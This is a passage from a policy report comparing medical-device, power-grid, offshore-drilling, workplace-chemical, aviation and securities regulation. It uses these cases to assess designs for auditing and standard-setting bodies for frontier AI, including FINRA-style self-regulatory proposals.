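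Neither report shows whether devices reached patients sooner, because neither gives review times. According to the 2025 report, the FDA took an average of 33 days to respond to laboratories' applications, against a goal of 60. In minutes of a November 2025 meeting with industry, the FDA (2025) cited case studies in which accredited testing had rescued troubled submissions and sped them to market. It also said that ASCA submissions were doubling every year, but they rose by 66% in 2025.

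The FDA's audits are a reason for caution about quality. It audited four laboratories in 2025 and expelled two, while the other two cases were still open when it reported. The sample is tiny, and the FDA may have chosen laboratories it already doubted. But the FDA had agreed not to question these laboratories' methods, so a scheme like this needs regular audits from the beginning. The FDA had planned to start routine audits only in 2024, more than three years after it launched the pilot.

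### FDA staff on the committees

FDA specialists help both to develop standards and to apply them. According to FDA slides, internal groups identify the standards the agency needs, recommend which ones to recognise, and suggest which staff should sit on outside standards committees. A reviewer who has seen manufacturers exploit a vague test can therefore help to rewrite it. The reviewer also learns why the committee chose a particular limit, which helps when a manufacturer disputes what the limit means.

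Terry Woods, who directs the FDA division that handles recognition of standards, also chairs a committee on medical and surgical materials at ASTM International, a private standards body, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026) from ANSI, which coordinates American standards. Such dual roles help the two organizations share knowledge, but they make the FDA less independent of the standards body. An agency may hesitate to reject a compromise that its own staff negotiated, although the FDA's exclusion of parts of ISO 10993-1 from recognition suggests that it can still do so.

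These links proved fragile in early 2025, when the new administration restricted how FDA staff could communicate with outsiders. Colleagues on international committees found that FDA staff had "gone radio silent", according to Citeline's *US FDA's Absence Raises Concerns About International Standards Development*. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Experts*, reported that the FDA had missed a meeting of the ISO committee on quality management and later returned to listen but not to vote. The FDA therefore temporarily lost its vote on the future of the committee's main standard, which it had already decided to make compulsory.

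Job cuts made matters worse. MedTech Dive's *'Cracks show' as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* described the FDA's device center as overworked and understaffed after two rounds of firings in 2025. Al-Faruque reported that an executive at the device maker Philips told a conference that some of the center's specialists in AI and digital health had left. Staff losses like these can weaken a reserve power without any change in the law.

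### Who writes the standards, and how old are they?

Manufacturers know the most about their devices and can pay employees to attend meetings. Standards bodies try to limit manufacturers' influence through voting rules. On ASTM committees that classify members by interest, producers may not hold more than half the votes. At ISO, each country has one vote, whatever mix of experts it sends. These rules don't limit influence over drafting, so a company that sends three engineers to draft a test may shape it more than a patient representative who votes on the finished text. Little published evidence shows how often manufacturers on device committees get their way.

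Congress took more care over who sits on the committees that advise the FDA on its own binding standards. By law, each must include a non-voting consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. Section 514(c) sets no such condition for outside standards, requiring only that they come from a nationally or internationally recognised organisation.

Industry also influences the FDA's budget. Every five years the agency negotiates with device makers over the fees they pay and the performance goals, mostly about speed, that it accepts in return. At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA negotiated only with representatives of two trade associations and companies such as Medtronic and Boston Scientific. Patient groups had given their views separately, and the FDA summarised them. The FDA's requests included money to improve its audits of ASCA laboratories, so manufacturers were negotiating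 over how closely it would check the laboratories that test their products. According to MedTech Dive, the two sides had a draft agreement by July 2026 that includes faster advice before manufacturers submit a device and addresses complaints about the FDA's letters asking for more information.

The standards on the FDA's list vary greatly in age. The FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), an August notice updating the list, recognised 35 standards for the first time. Of these, 31 were for dentistry, including two from 1995 and 1996 on dental scalers, which are hand tools for scraping teeth and may be simple enough for a 30-year-old standard to be adequate.

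The age of standards is more of a problem for software. Only one of the 35 was a software standard, and it covered how to record sleep and exercise data. The main international standard for developing device software, IEC 62304, dates from 2006. The committee amended it in 2015, but a proposed second edition failed in a 2021 vote. Epstein Becker Green found no clear growth in the FDA's recognition of software standards up to 2024, although its count left out any that the FDA had since removed.

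In February 2026 the FDA recognised AAMI CR515, a report on the cybersecurity of devices that use machine learning (Arnett, 2026, *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI/ML-Enabled Device Cybersecurity*). By then it had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices. It could do so because its reviewers judge each device individually and can ask for evidence that no standard covers. A regulator that could only check compliance with published standards would have had to wait for committees to write them or let the devices through.

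### Europe's private certifiers and the PIP fraud

In Europe, most medical devices go on sale without approval from a public agency. Manufacturers certify the simplest devices themselves. For riskier ones, they choose and pay a notified body, usually a private company, which a national authority has designated to certify products. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can remove dangerous devices from the market. Notified bodies compete for customers, so a strict one risks losing business to more lenient ones.

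Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, used the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and the design documents for its implants, which named an approved medical silicone. But for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper silicone not approved for implants, and hid the evidence when auditors came.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, later argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud, because PIP was not buying the silicone it claimed to use.

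French inspectors discovered the unapproved silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then about 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, including some 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British expert group found in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term health risk from the silicone. Many women still needed another operation. PIP went bankrupt, and a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

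The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice and sent PIP a warning letter. The inspection did not uncover the later silicone fraud, and it does not prove that the FDA would have done so. But PIP could not replace the FDA with a more lenient inspector.

With PIP bankrupt, victims sued TÜV Rheinland, which said PIP had deceived it too. In Schmitt's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law.

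National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason for suspicion. In 2020 the same court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, where thousands of women had sued, the Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A law that relies on private verifiers should therefore specify what they must inspect and whom they must compensate if they fail to inspect it.

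### Stricter checks, and proposals to relax them

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, addressed several of these failures. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer buys matches the number of devices it makes, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover to compensate patients. Teams from the Commission and several countries help assess each notified body before a national authority can designate it.

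The regulation also gave the Commission a stronger reserve power to issue its own "common specifications" if no harmonised standard exists or the existing ones are inadequate. This power was useful because standards were late. The Commission published its first list of harmonised standards under the new regulation in July 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, and the list contained five standards.

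Stricter supervision created a queue for certificates. About 80 notified bodies had worked under the old rules, but only about 50 had qualified under the new rules by 2025. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so in 2023 it extended the deadlines to 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others. A law that required outside audits of frontier AI could cause a similar queue if too few auditors qualified in time.

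In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some rules. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed five years, auditors could do more of their work remotely, and their duty to make regular unannounced visits would be weaker. Small companies would pay lower fees, and innovative devices would get faster routes to market. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the changes become law. Some of the existing requirements probably do little for patients, since a well-understood device hardly needs a full review on a fixed date. But cutting surprise visits is a poor way to save money, because PIP's deception depended on knowing when the auditors would come.

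### What frontier AI has in common with devices

Frontier AI regulators would face some of the same problems. For example, a dishonest developer could prepare for an announced audit, as PIP did. The remedy for PIP would also work well for AI. If a developer claimed to have spent 10,000 hours of computing time trying to draw out a model's biological knowledge, an auditor could check the claim against the company's computing records.

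Device regulation also offers a promising way to handle frequent updates. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A frontier developer could similarly get advance approval for minor updates, but a new and much more capable model would need fresh testing.

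Every medical device has an intended use, which determines what its maker has to prove. The maker of the heart patch must show that it measures heart rate, and doesn't need to test whether it can also diagnose cancer. A general-purpose AI model has no intended use that limits testing in this way. Standard-setters can partly solve this by defining a specific misuse to test for, as in the biological-weapons test, but they would have to think of each misuse first. ASCA also covers only tests with established pass marks, which AI uplift tests do not yet have.

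Device regulators can also learn from patients' outcomes. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal hip implant from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, without requiring a clinical trial. Laboratory tests had not shown how quickly the implant could wear when surgeons set it at a steeper angle. But national hip registries showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after surgeons had fitted about 93,000 of them. Some harms from AI, such as cyberattacks or bad medical advice, may be common enough for regulators to learn about them from similar records.

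Three failures among 300 hip patients would be a good result, but three cases of catastrophic misuse of AI, such as biological attacks, would be a disaster. If such events occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none in a given period is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number in that period. This probability is 5% when λ is about 3, so a record with no events can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of up to three over the next period of the same length. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely much more on tests before release, and would have little chance to find out whether those tests predicted anything.

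The American device system also depends on the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Manufacturers declare conformity because it makes a compulsory review easier. American frontier developers don't need government approval to release a model, so recognising a voluntary AI standard would not save them work. Legislators would have to give them another reason to follow it, such as a legal duty to pass some adequate test, which developers could meet most easily by following the recognised standard.

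## What happens when safety regulators depend on standards written by industry?

The FDA could reject parts of ISO 10993-1 because its staff understood the clauses and manufacturers needed its permission to sell. Regulators of power stations, offshore wells and workplace chemicals have also relied on standards that industry wrote or influenced, but they did much less to correct them. Hundreds of people died as a result of their failures. Hundreds also died in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, even though the agency that approved it had full powers over both standards and enforcement.

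### Winter protection for power stations

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the private organisation that writes and enforces American electricity standards. Electricity companies draft much of the text and then vote on it. Ten groups have votes, including generators, grid owners, large customers and state regulators. A standard needs about two-thirds of the weighted vote before it goes to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval.

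In February 2011, pipes, valves and instruments froze at power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. Operators cut off customers to stop the whole Texas grid from collapsing. About 4.4 million customers lost power at some point, according to FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011). The report lists six earlier cold spells in the region since 1983. Regulators had recommended winter protection after a 1989 storm, but the advice was voluntary and companies gradually stopped following it (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

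This time the staff of FERC and NERC recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC began work on one in September 2012. All five members of the drafting team worked for electricity companies. They were about to publish a revised proposal when, on 2 April 2013, NERC's staff told them that two NERC committees wanted the work to stop. The committees blamed the 2011 outages on companies' failure to share knowledge, and preferred a voluntary guideline that one of them had approved a month earlier. The drafting team gave in and acknowledged in NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) that the "prevailing opinion of the industry" was against a standard.

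Companies had argued that NERC did not require a generator to be available all the time, and that winter protection would pay off only on rare occasions (Whieldon (2019), in *FERC/NERC report on 2018 cold snap finds mandatory generator standard needed*). That may have been true for a power station's owner, who loses only the plant's sales when it freezes, but customers lose far more. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later estimated that the 2021 blackout cost Texas $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if such a storm came only once in 50 years, the lower figure would average $1.6 billion a year.

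Cold weather caused widespread outages again in 2014 and 2018. After the 2018 outages, FERC and NERC (2019) found that a third of the plant owners and operators they surveyed had made no preparations for winter, and again recommended a mandatory standard. FERC could have ordered NERC to write one at any time since 2011, but it had left the decision to NERC.

The worst failure came on 15 February 2021, when so many Texan power stations stopped that operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They cut off customers for nearly three days. FERC and NERC reported in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) that more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

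A standard in 2013 might not have prevented this. The 2012 proposal would mainly have required companies to write winter plans and follow them. Texas law already required winter protection, but the state set no specific level and did not enforce the law aggressively, as NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, told Congress (The Hill's *Regulator*). Only 7% of generating units on the main Texas grid lacked a plan. Yet 81% of the freezing failures across the region happened at temperatures the equipment was supposed to withstand, so many plans must have been poor or poorly followed. Problems with natural gas supply caused another 27% of all the outages, and NERC's standards do not cover gas wells. A standard would have been useful only if it specified a temperature and somebody checked the equipment.

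Such a standard took several more years.

| FERC's approval | What the standard added | In force |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A duty to have a winter plan | April 2023 |
| February 2023 | A duty to protect the equipment itself | Never, because the next version replaced it |
| June 2024 | Clearer duties and deadlines for repairs | October 2024, with a later start for some duties |
| September 2025 | Outside approval of exemptions | October 2025 |

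None of these duties was in force when another winter storm, Elliott, forced blackouts in the south-eastern United States in December 2022. The 2024 version required existing plants to be able to run at their local "extreme cold weather temperature", or to have a plan to fix the problem. NERC defines that temperature as the one that marks the coldest 0.2% of winter hours since 2000, which is about four hours per winter on average. The duty for existing plants was due to start in October 2025, more than 14 years after the 2011 report.

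Industry votes remained an obstacle even after 210 deaths. A ballot failed in late 2023, about two months before FERC's deadline (NERC's *Board Urges Action on Cold Weather Standard*). NERC submitted a revised text on the day it was due, but the text let owners avoid protecting a plant by citing "unreasonable cost" or "good business practices". In its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024), FERC told NERC to replace these phrases with terms that an auditor could check. A group of grid operators had asked FERC to send the whole standard back, but FERC refused because the earlier, weaker version would then have taken effect.

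The next draft won 44.54% of the vote, short of the 67% it needed. Some opponents may have had honest doubts about the drafting. In January 2025 NERC's board invoked a special power to proceed without the industry's approval (NERC, 2025). FERC approved the standard that September in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). NERC's enforcement staff must now confirm any owner's claim that it cannot protect a plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that some of the permitted excuses, such as a cost high enough to make the plant close early, were still too subjective to audit. FERC ordered NERC to report every two years on whether the standard is working and whether the regional enforcers apply it consistently (FERC, *Reliability Standard Updates*, 2025). In February 2026 NERC's board approved changes to how NERC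 starts, develops and ballots standards (Mitchell, *NERC standard modernization effort moves to implementation phase*).

Early results are encouraging. Unplanned outages fell sharply in the winter storms of 2025/26, and better preparation and power transfers between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts (Howland, 2026, *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*). But companies had their own reasons to prepare after 2021, so the new rules may not explain all of the improvement. The grid still ran "very close to the edge" during one of the storms (Patel, 2026, *Five Winters After Uri*). In November Robb warned that serious winter risks remained, although most generators had prepared (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

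This failure happened because industry had too much control over whether a standard existed at all. Separating standard-setting from enforcement did not cause it, since NERC would also have enforced the standard that it declined to write. FERC had engineers who understood the problem and the legal power to order a standard, but it did not use that power for a decade, so r in the earlier capture calculation was close to zero.

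### Deepwater Horizon and the American Petroleum Institute

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, both wrote and enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling. But many of those rules incorporated by reference standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, which also lobbies the government for its members.

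On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, setting fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. A month after the explosion, President Obama created the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate.

The immediate causes of the explosion were mistakes by BP and its contractors. Hours beforehand, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in. The readings suggested a leak, but the crew convinced themselves that the cement had sealed the well. Neither federal regulations nor industry standards required this test or explained how to run or interpret it.

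The commission blamed such gaps partly on API. It found API's ability to set reliable standards "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate" (quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*). API regularly opposed regulations that officials believed would make drilling safer, because they could also make it more expensive. Its standards increasingly reflected what almost every company could already do rather than best practice. MMS relied on API's work, so these weaknesses passed into federal rules.

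API had also delayed a binding rule, much as NERC's committees did. In 1991 MMS considered requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management programme. API asked for time to write its own recommended practice, which it published in 1993, and MMS left the programmes voluntary. MMS's successor made them compulsory in October 2010, six months after the explosion, and based the rule on API's text. Voluntary safety frameworks could similarly delay binding AI standards, especially if legislators treat having a framework as proof that a company is managing the risk.

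API replied that judging the whole industry by a single incident did a "disservice" to people committed to safety (Facing South, *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture*, 2011). API also said that companies had taken steps to improve safety and that it was developing a programme for deepwater operations (Safety+Health, *Government, industry unprepared for risks*). One blowout can't show how often weak standards cause accidents. But API had a conflict of interest before the blowout, and a good safety record would not have removed it.

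The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had problems of its own. It collected billions of dollars a year from the companies it regulated, which gave the government a reason to keep them drilling. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In May 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and meals from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

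When the government split up MMS, it kept standard-setting and enforcement together. In October 2010 it moved revenue collection to a new office. A year later it gave leasing to one bureau and the writing and enforcement of safety rules to another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). This was sensible, because the conflict inside MMS was between money and safety. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that BSEE had still not fixed important weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

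API kept its double role. In *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, the campaign group Oil Change International compared this role with the conflict of interest that had just led the government to reorganise MMS. The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute independent of API, modelled on the one nuclear power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry instead pressed ahead with a safety role for API (Oil Change International's *Compromised API set for key safety role*) and opened its Center for Offshore Safety inside API in 2011. BSEE has also continued to use API's standards. Its 2016 rule on well control incorporated API's standard for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, but added requirements of its own.

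MMS could have done the same before 2010, since it had full legal power to write a rule on the pressure test. But it had few inspectors and depended on API for expertise, so it was poorly placed to notice that the rule was missing.

### How private chemical limits became law

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces American workplace standards on behalf of the Secretary of Labor. When Congress passed the workplace safety law in 1970, it wanted protection to begin quickly, so it gave the Secretary two years to adopt existing federal standards and consensus standards without the usual consultation.

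OSHA used this shortcut in May 1971 to set limits on several hundred airborne chemicals. About 400 of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association, whose members at the time worked mainly for governments and universities. The Labor Department had applied the list to many federal contractors in 1969, so the private guidelines were already federal standards that OSHA could adopt.

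In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished company communications had been important in setting ACGIH's limits for 104 substances. For 15 of these, ACGIH's written justification relied on nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of these communications, mostly without success. From 1970, ACGIH's committee also listed company employees as consultants, and gave some from Dow and DuPont the main responsibility for limits on their own employers' chemicals.

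ACGIH published a defence in 1990. Defenders of the limits argued that the company consultants could not vote, and that a manufacturer often had the only data on its own chemical. They also pointed out that ACGIH intended its limits as guidelines for trained professionals and had warned against treating them as a sharp line between safe and dangerous exposure. That fairly answers part of the criticism, since Congress and the Labor Department had turned the guidelines into law. But a company that holds all the data can influence a committee without a vote, and outsiders can't check its claims if they are not allowed to read its letters. Castleman and Ziem's figure of 104 is not the number of federal limits that depended on company letters, however, because they covered ACGIH's work well after 1968.

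In 1990, S.A. Roach and S.M. Rappaport tested the limits another way, by looking up the human studies that ACGIH had cited. In most of the studies with usable data on exposures at or below the limit, some workers had suffered ill effects. The limits correlated much more closely with the exposures measured in workplaces than with the amount of harm. This suggests that the committee often chose a level that industry could already achieve, much as API did offshore.

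OSHA could replace a bad limit, and in 1974 it did so quickly. Its limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, was 500 parts per million. In January the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer. In April OSHA cut the limit to 50 by emergency order, and in October it issued a permanent limit of 1 part per million.

OSHA has rarely set exposure limits as quickly as it did in 1971. In 1989 it tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. An appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, separately for each substance, that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that companies could meet the new limit. The 1971 limits came back into force. OSHA now publishes newer recommendations beside its own limits and warns that many of its limits are out of date. A legislature that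 gave today's AI safety frameworks legal force as a temporary measure could find them similarly hard to replace.

### NIOSH recommends, OSHA decides

The 1970 law also created the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal body that studies hazards and recommends exposure limits. NIOSH belongs to the health department and can't make a limit binding or fine an employer. OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department, can do both. The law therefore separates scientific advice from regulation but leaves both standard-setting and enforcement to OSHA.

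Regulators can take decades to act on good advice. Cutting stone or concrete releases silica dust, for which NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1974. OSHA did not adopt that limit until 2016, when it estimated that the new rule would save more than 600 lives a year.

In a 2012 report, the GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA had issued between 1981 and 2010. It found that they took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. It attributed the delays to extra procedural requirements, changing priorities, and the demanding evidence that courts expect if somebody challenges a standard. It also recommended that OSHA and NIOSH work together more consistently.

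These figures weaken the argument that an integrated agency can quickly turn what its inspectors learn into better rules, since OSHA has always employed both inspectors and rule-writers. But most of the obstacles came from Congress, the White House and the courts, and a separate government standard-setter would probably have faced them too.

American mining law makes NIOSH's advice harder to ignore. When NIOSH recommends a new mining standard, the Secretary of Labor has 60 days to propose it as a rule, send it to an advisory committee or publish reasons for refusing. Legislators could require an AI regulator to answer CAISI's recommendations in the same way. The regulator could still reject a recommendation, but it could not leave one unanswered for decades.

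### The Boeing 737 MAX

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would model an AI regulator on the FAA, which writes aircraft safety standards, certifies new designs and punishes violations. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this for the FAA, and just over 40 FAA staff supervised them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

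The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not tell the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need about the change.

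FAA standards require more protection against faults with more serious consequences. Boeing decided that an MCAS fault would not be catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this finding with the FAA.

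Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

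In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to individually approve the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf, and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems like MCAS. The law kept delegation in place. Abolishing it would have required a very large increase in FAA staff, and the safety record under delegation had been excellent, with accidents on American passenger airlines killing one passenger from March 2009 to the end of 2018.

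The FAA's rules already required strong protection against catastrophic faults, but Boeing controlled much of the information used to decide whether a fault counted as catastrophic. A frontier developer could similarly avoid the biological-weapons test if the law required it only for dangerous models and let the developer decide whether its own model was dangerous.

### Would separation have helped?

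Integration, industry influence, weak oversight and lack of staff often occurred together, but their importance differed.

| Failure | Were the two jobs separated? | Industry's influence | Public power to correct it | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas blackout | No | Decisive: industry committees stopped the standard | Strong, but FERC did not use it | Not the main problem |
| Deepwater Horizon | No | Strong: API wrote many of the rules | Full, but MMS seldom used it | Severe shortage |
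| Outdated chemical limits | No, although NIOSH only advises | Strong on some of the original limits | Real, but slow and limited by courts | A smaller problem than procedure |
| 737 MAX | No | Strong: Boeing did much of the checking | Full, but the FAA acted late | Too few to supervise Boeing closely |

These cases show that combining standard-setting and enforcement in one agency gives little protection if industry controls the text of the standards or the facts the agency relies on. They can't show that integrated agencies fail more often, because such agencies are common in American safety regulation and investigators write long reports about disasters, not uneventful years.

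Separating standard-setting from enforcement probably would not have prevented the failures. An independent enforcer of winter protection would have had no standard to enforce in 2021. A separate board of drilling engineers might have noticed the missing rule on pressure tests, but only if the government had paid for experts who did not depend on API. The independent standards board that the House wanted in 1970 might have given chemical limits more attention than OSHA did, though companies could still have challenged the limits in court. For the 737 MAX, more FAA engineers with direct access to Boeing's test results would probably have helped more than a new institution.

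Changing what happens when no one writes a standard might have been more useful. Power companies were free to do nothing when NERC refused to write one, and so were drillers while MMS waited for API. Legislators could let a public AI regulator issue a temporary standard if the usual standard-setter misses a deadline. OSHA's emergency limit on vinyl chloride is a precedent, but this power needs a firm legal basis. Courts blocked OSHA's emergency limit on asbestos in 1984 and its emergency rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing in 2022.

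## Can one industry-funded body do both jobs, as FINRA does for brokers?

NERC, whose industry voters delayed winter protection for power stations, is an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Most proposals for an AI SRO copy a different one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has a stronger reserve power than FERC has over NERC, because it can rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

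### From rule to expulsion

Nearly every firm that trades securities for American customers must belong to FINRA, so expelling a firm usually puts it out of business. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an annual budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which asks for public comments. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the whole process can take up to 240 days. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. With a similar fast track, an AI body could replace an outdated question in the biological-weapons test immediately.

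FINRA's examiners check whether firms obey the rules, and may find, for example, that a firm has overcharged its customers. They cannot issue subpoenas, but members must hand over documents and testify on request, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses.

1. FINRA's lawyers reach a settlement, as they do in most cases, or file a complaint.
2. A panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the evidence. It can order fines, compensation, suspension or expulsion.
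3. The firm can appeal to a FINRA committee, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

FINRA has a mixed record on discipline. In a 2019 study, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its public files on financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the files, but it left many repeat offenders working in the industry.

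### How the SEC gained control

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it let stock exchanges keep governing their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and those brokers formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes this remark to show how much has changed.

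Self-government often served the members better than their customers. The New York Stock Exchange had fixed minimum commissions since 1792, and by the 1960s large investors were therefore paying far more than their trades cost to carry out. In the late 1960s, many brokers collapsed because they could not process the paperwork from a surge in trading. The SEC abolished fixed commissions in May 1975, and a month later Congress amended the law to require SEC approval for most new SRO rules. The amendments also let the SEC add to or delete from existing rules and review a wider range of penalties.

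These powers did not prevent the next scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, which NASD owned. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in 70 of the shares almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC found in 1996 that NASD had failed to police its dealers, and made it spend another $100 million on oversight. NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary. In 2007 NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

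FINRA later missed Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, although NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, according to a review for FINRA's board. But the SEC also missed Stanford's fraud, and it missed Bernard Madoff's larger one despite repeated complaints, so these cases are poor evidence that a government agency would have done better than an SRO. The Nasdaq scandal is more specific to SROs because the members who profited from lax enforcement also helped run the enforcer.

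### Four plans for an AI version

In April 2026 Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress require frontier developers to join an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO). Thomas would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes every major American frontier developer except xAI. Each company would have a board seat and pay fees, and a new government agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. If a model scored above a threshold on a biological-risk test, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer.

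In June, Google published its own plan for what it called a FARO, a body that would follow FINRA's structure. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says the plan would cover foreign models as well as American ones. In the long term, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out a more detailed version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body that would write tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every three months and eventually keep some secret, so that developers could not train models to pass. Developers would at first submit models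 voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States.

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process had proved effective. If developers had a veto over that decision, the voluntary stage could last for years, as it did with offshore drillers' safety programmes. Congress could avoid this by setting a start date for the compulsory stage in the original law.

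Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing by mid-July. The proposed regulator would be independent and would vet models with industry's input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas, citing Bloomberg, says the SEC would supervise it, while Gadinis says it would report to a Treasury official.

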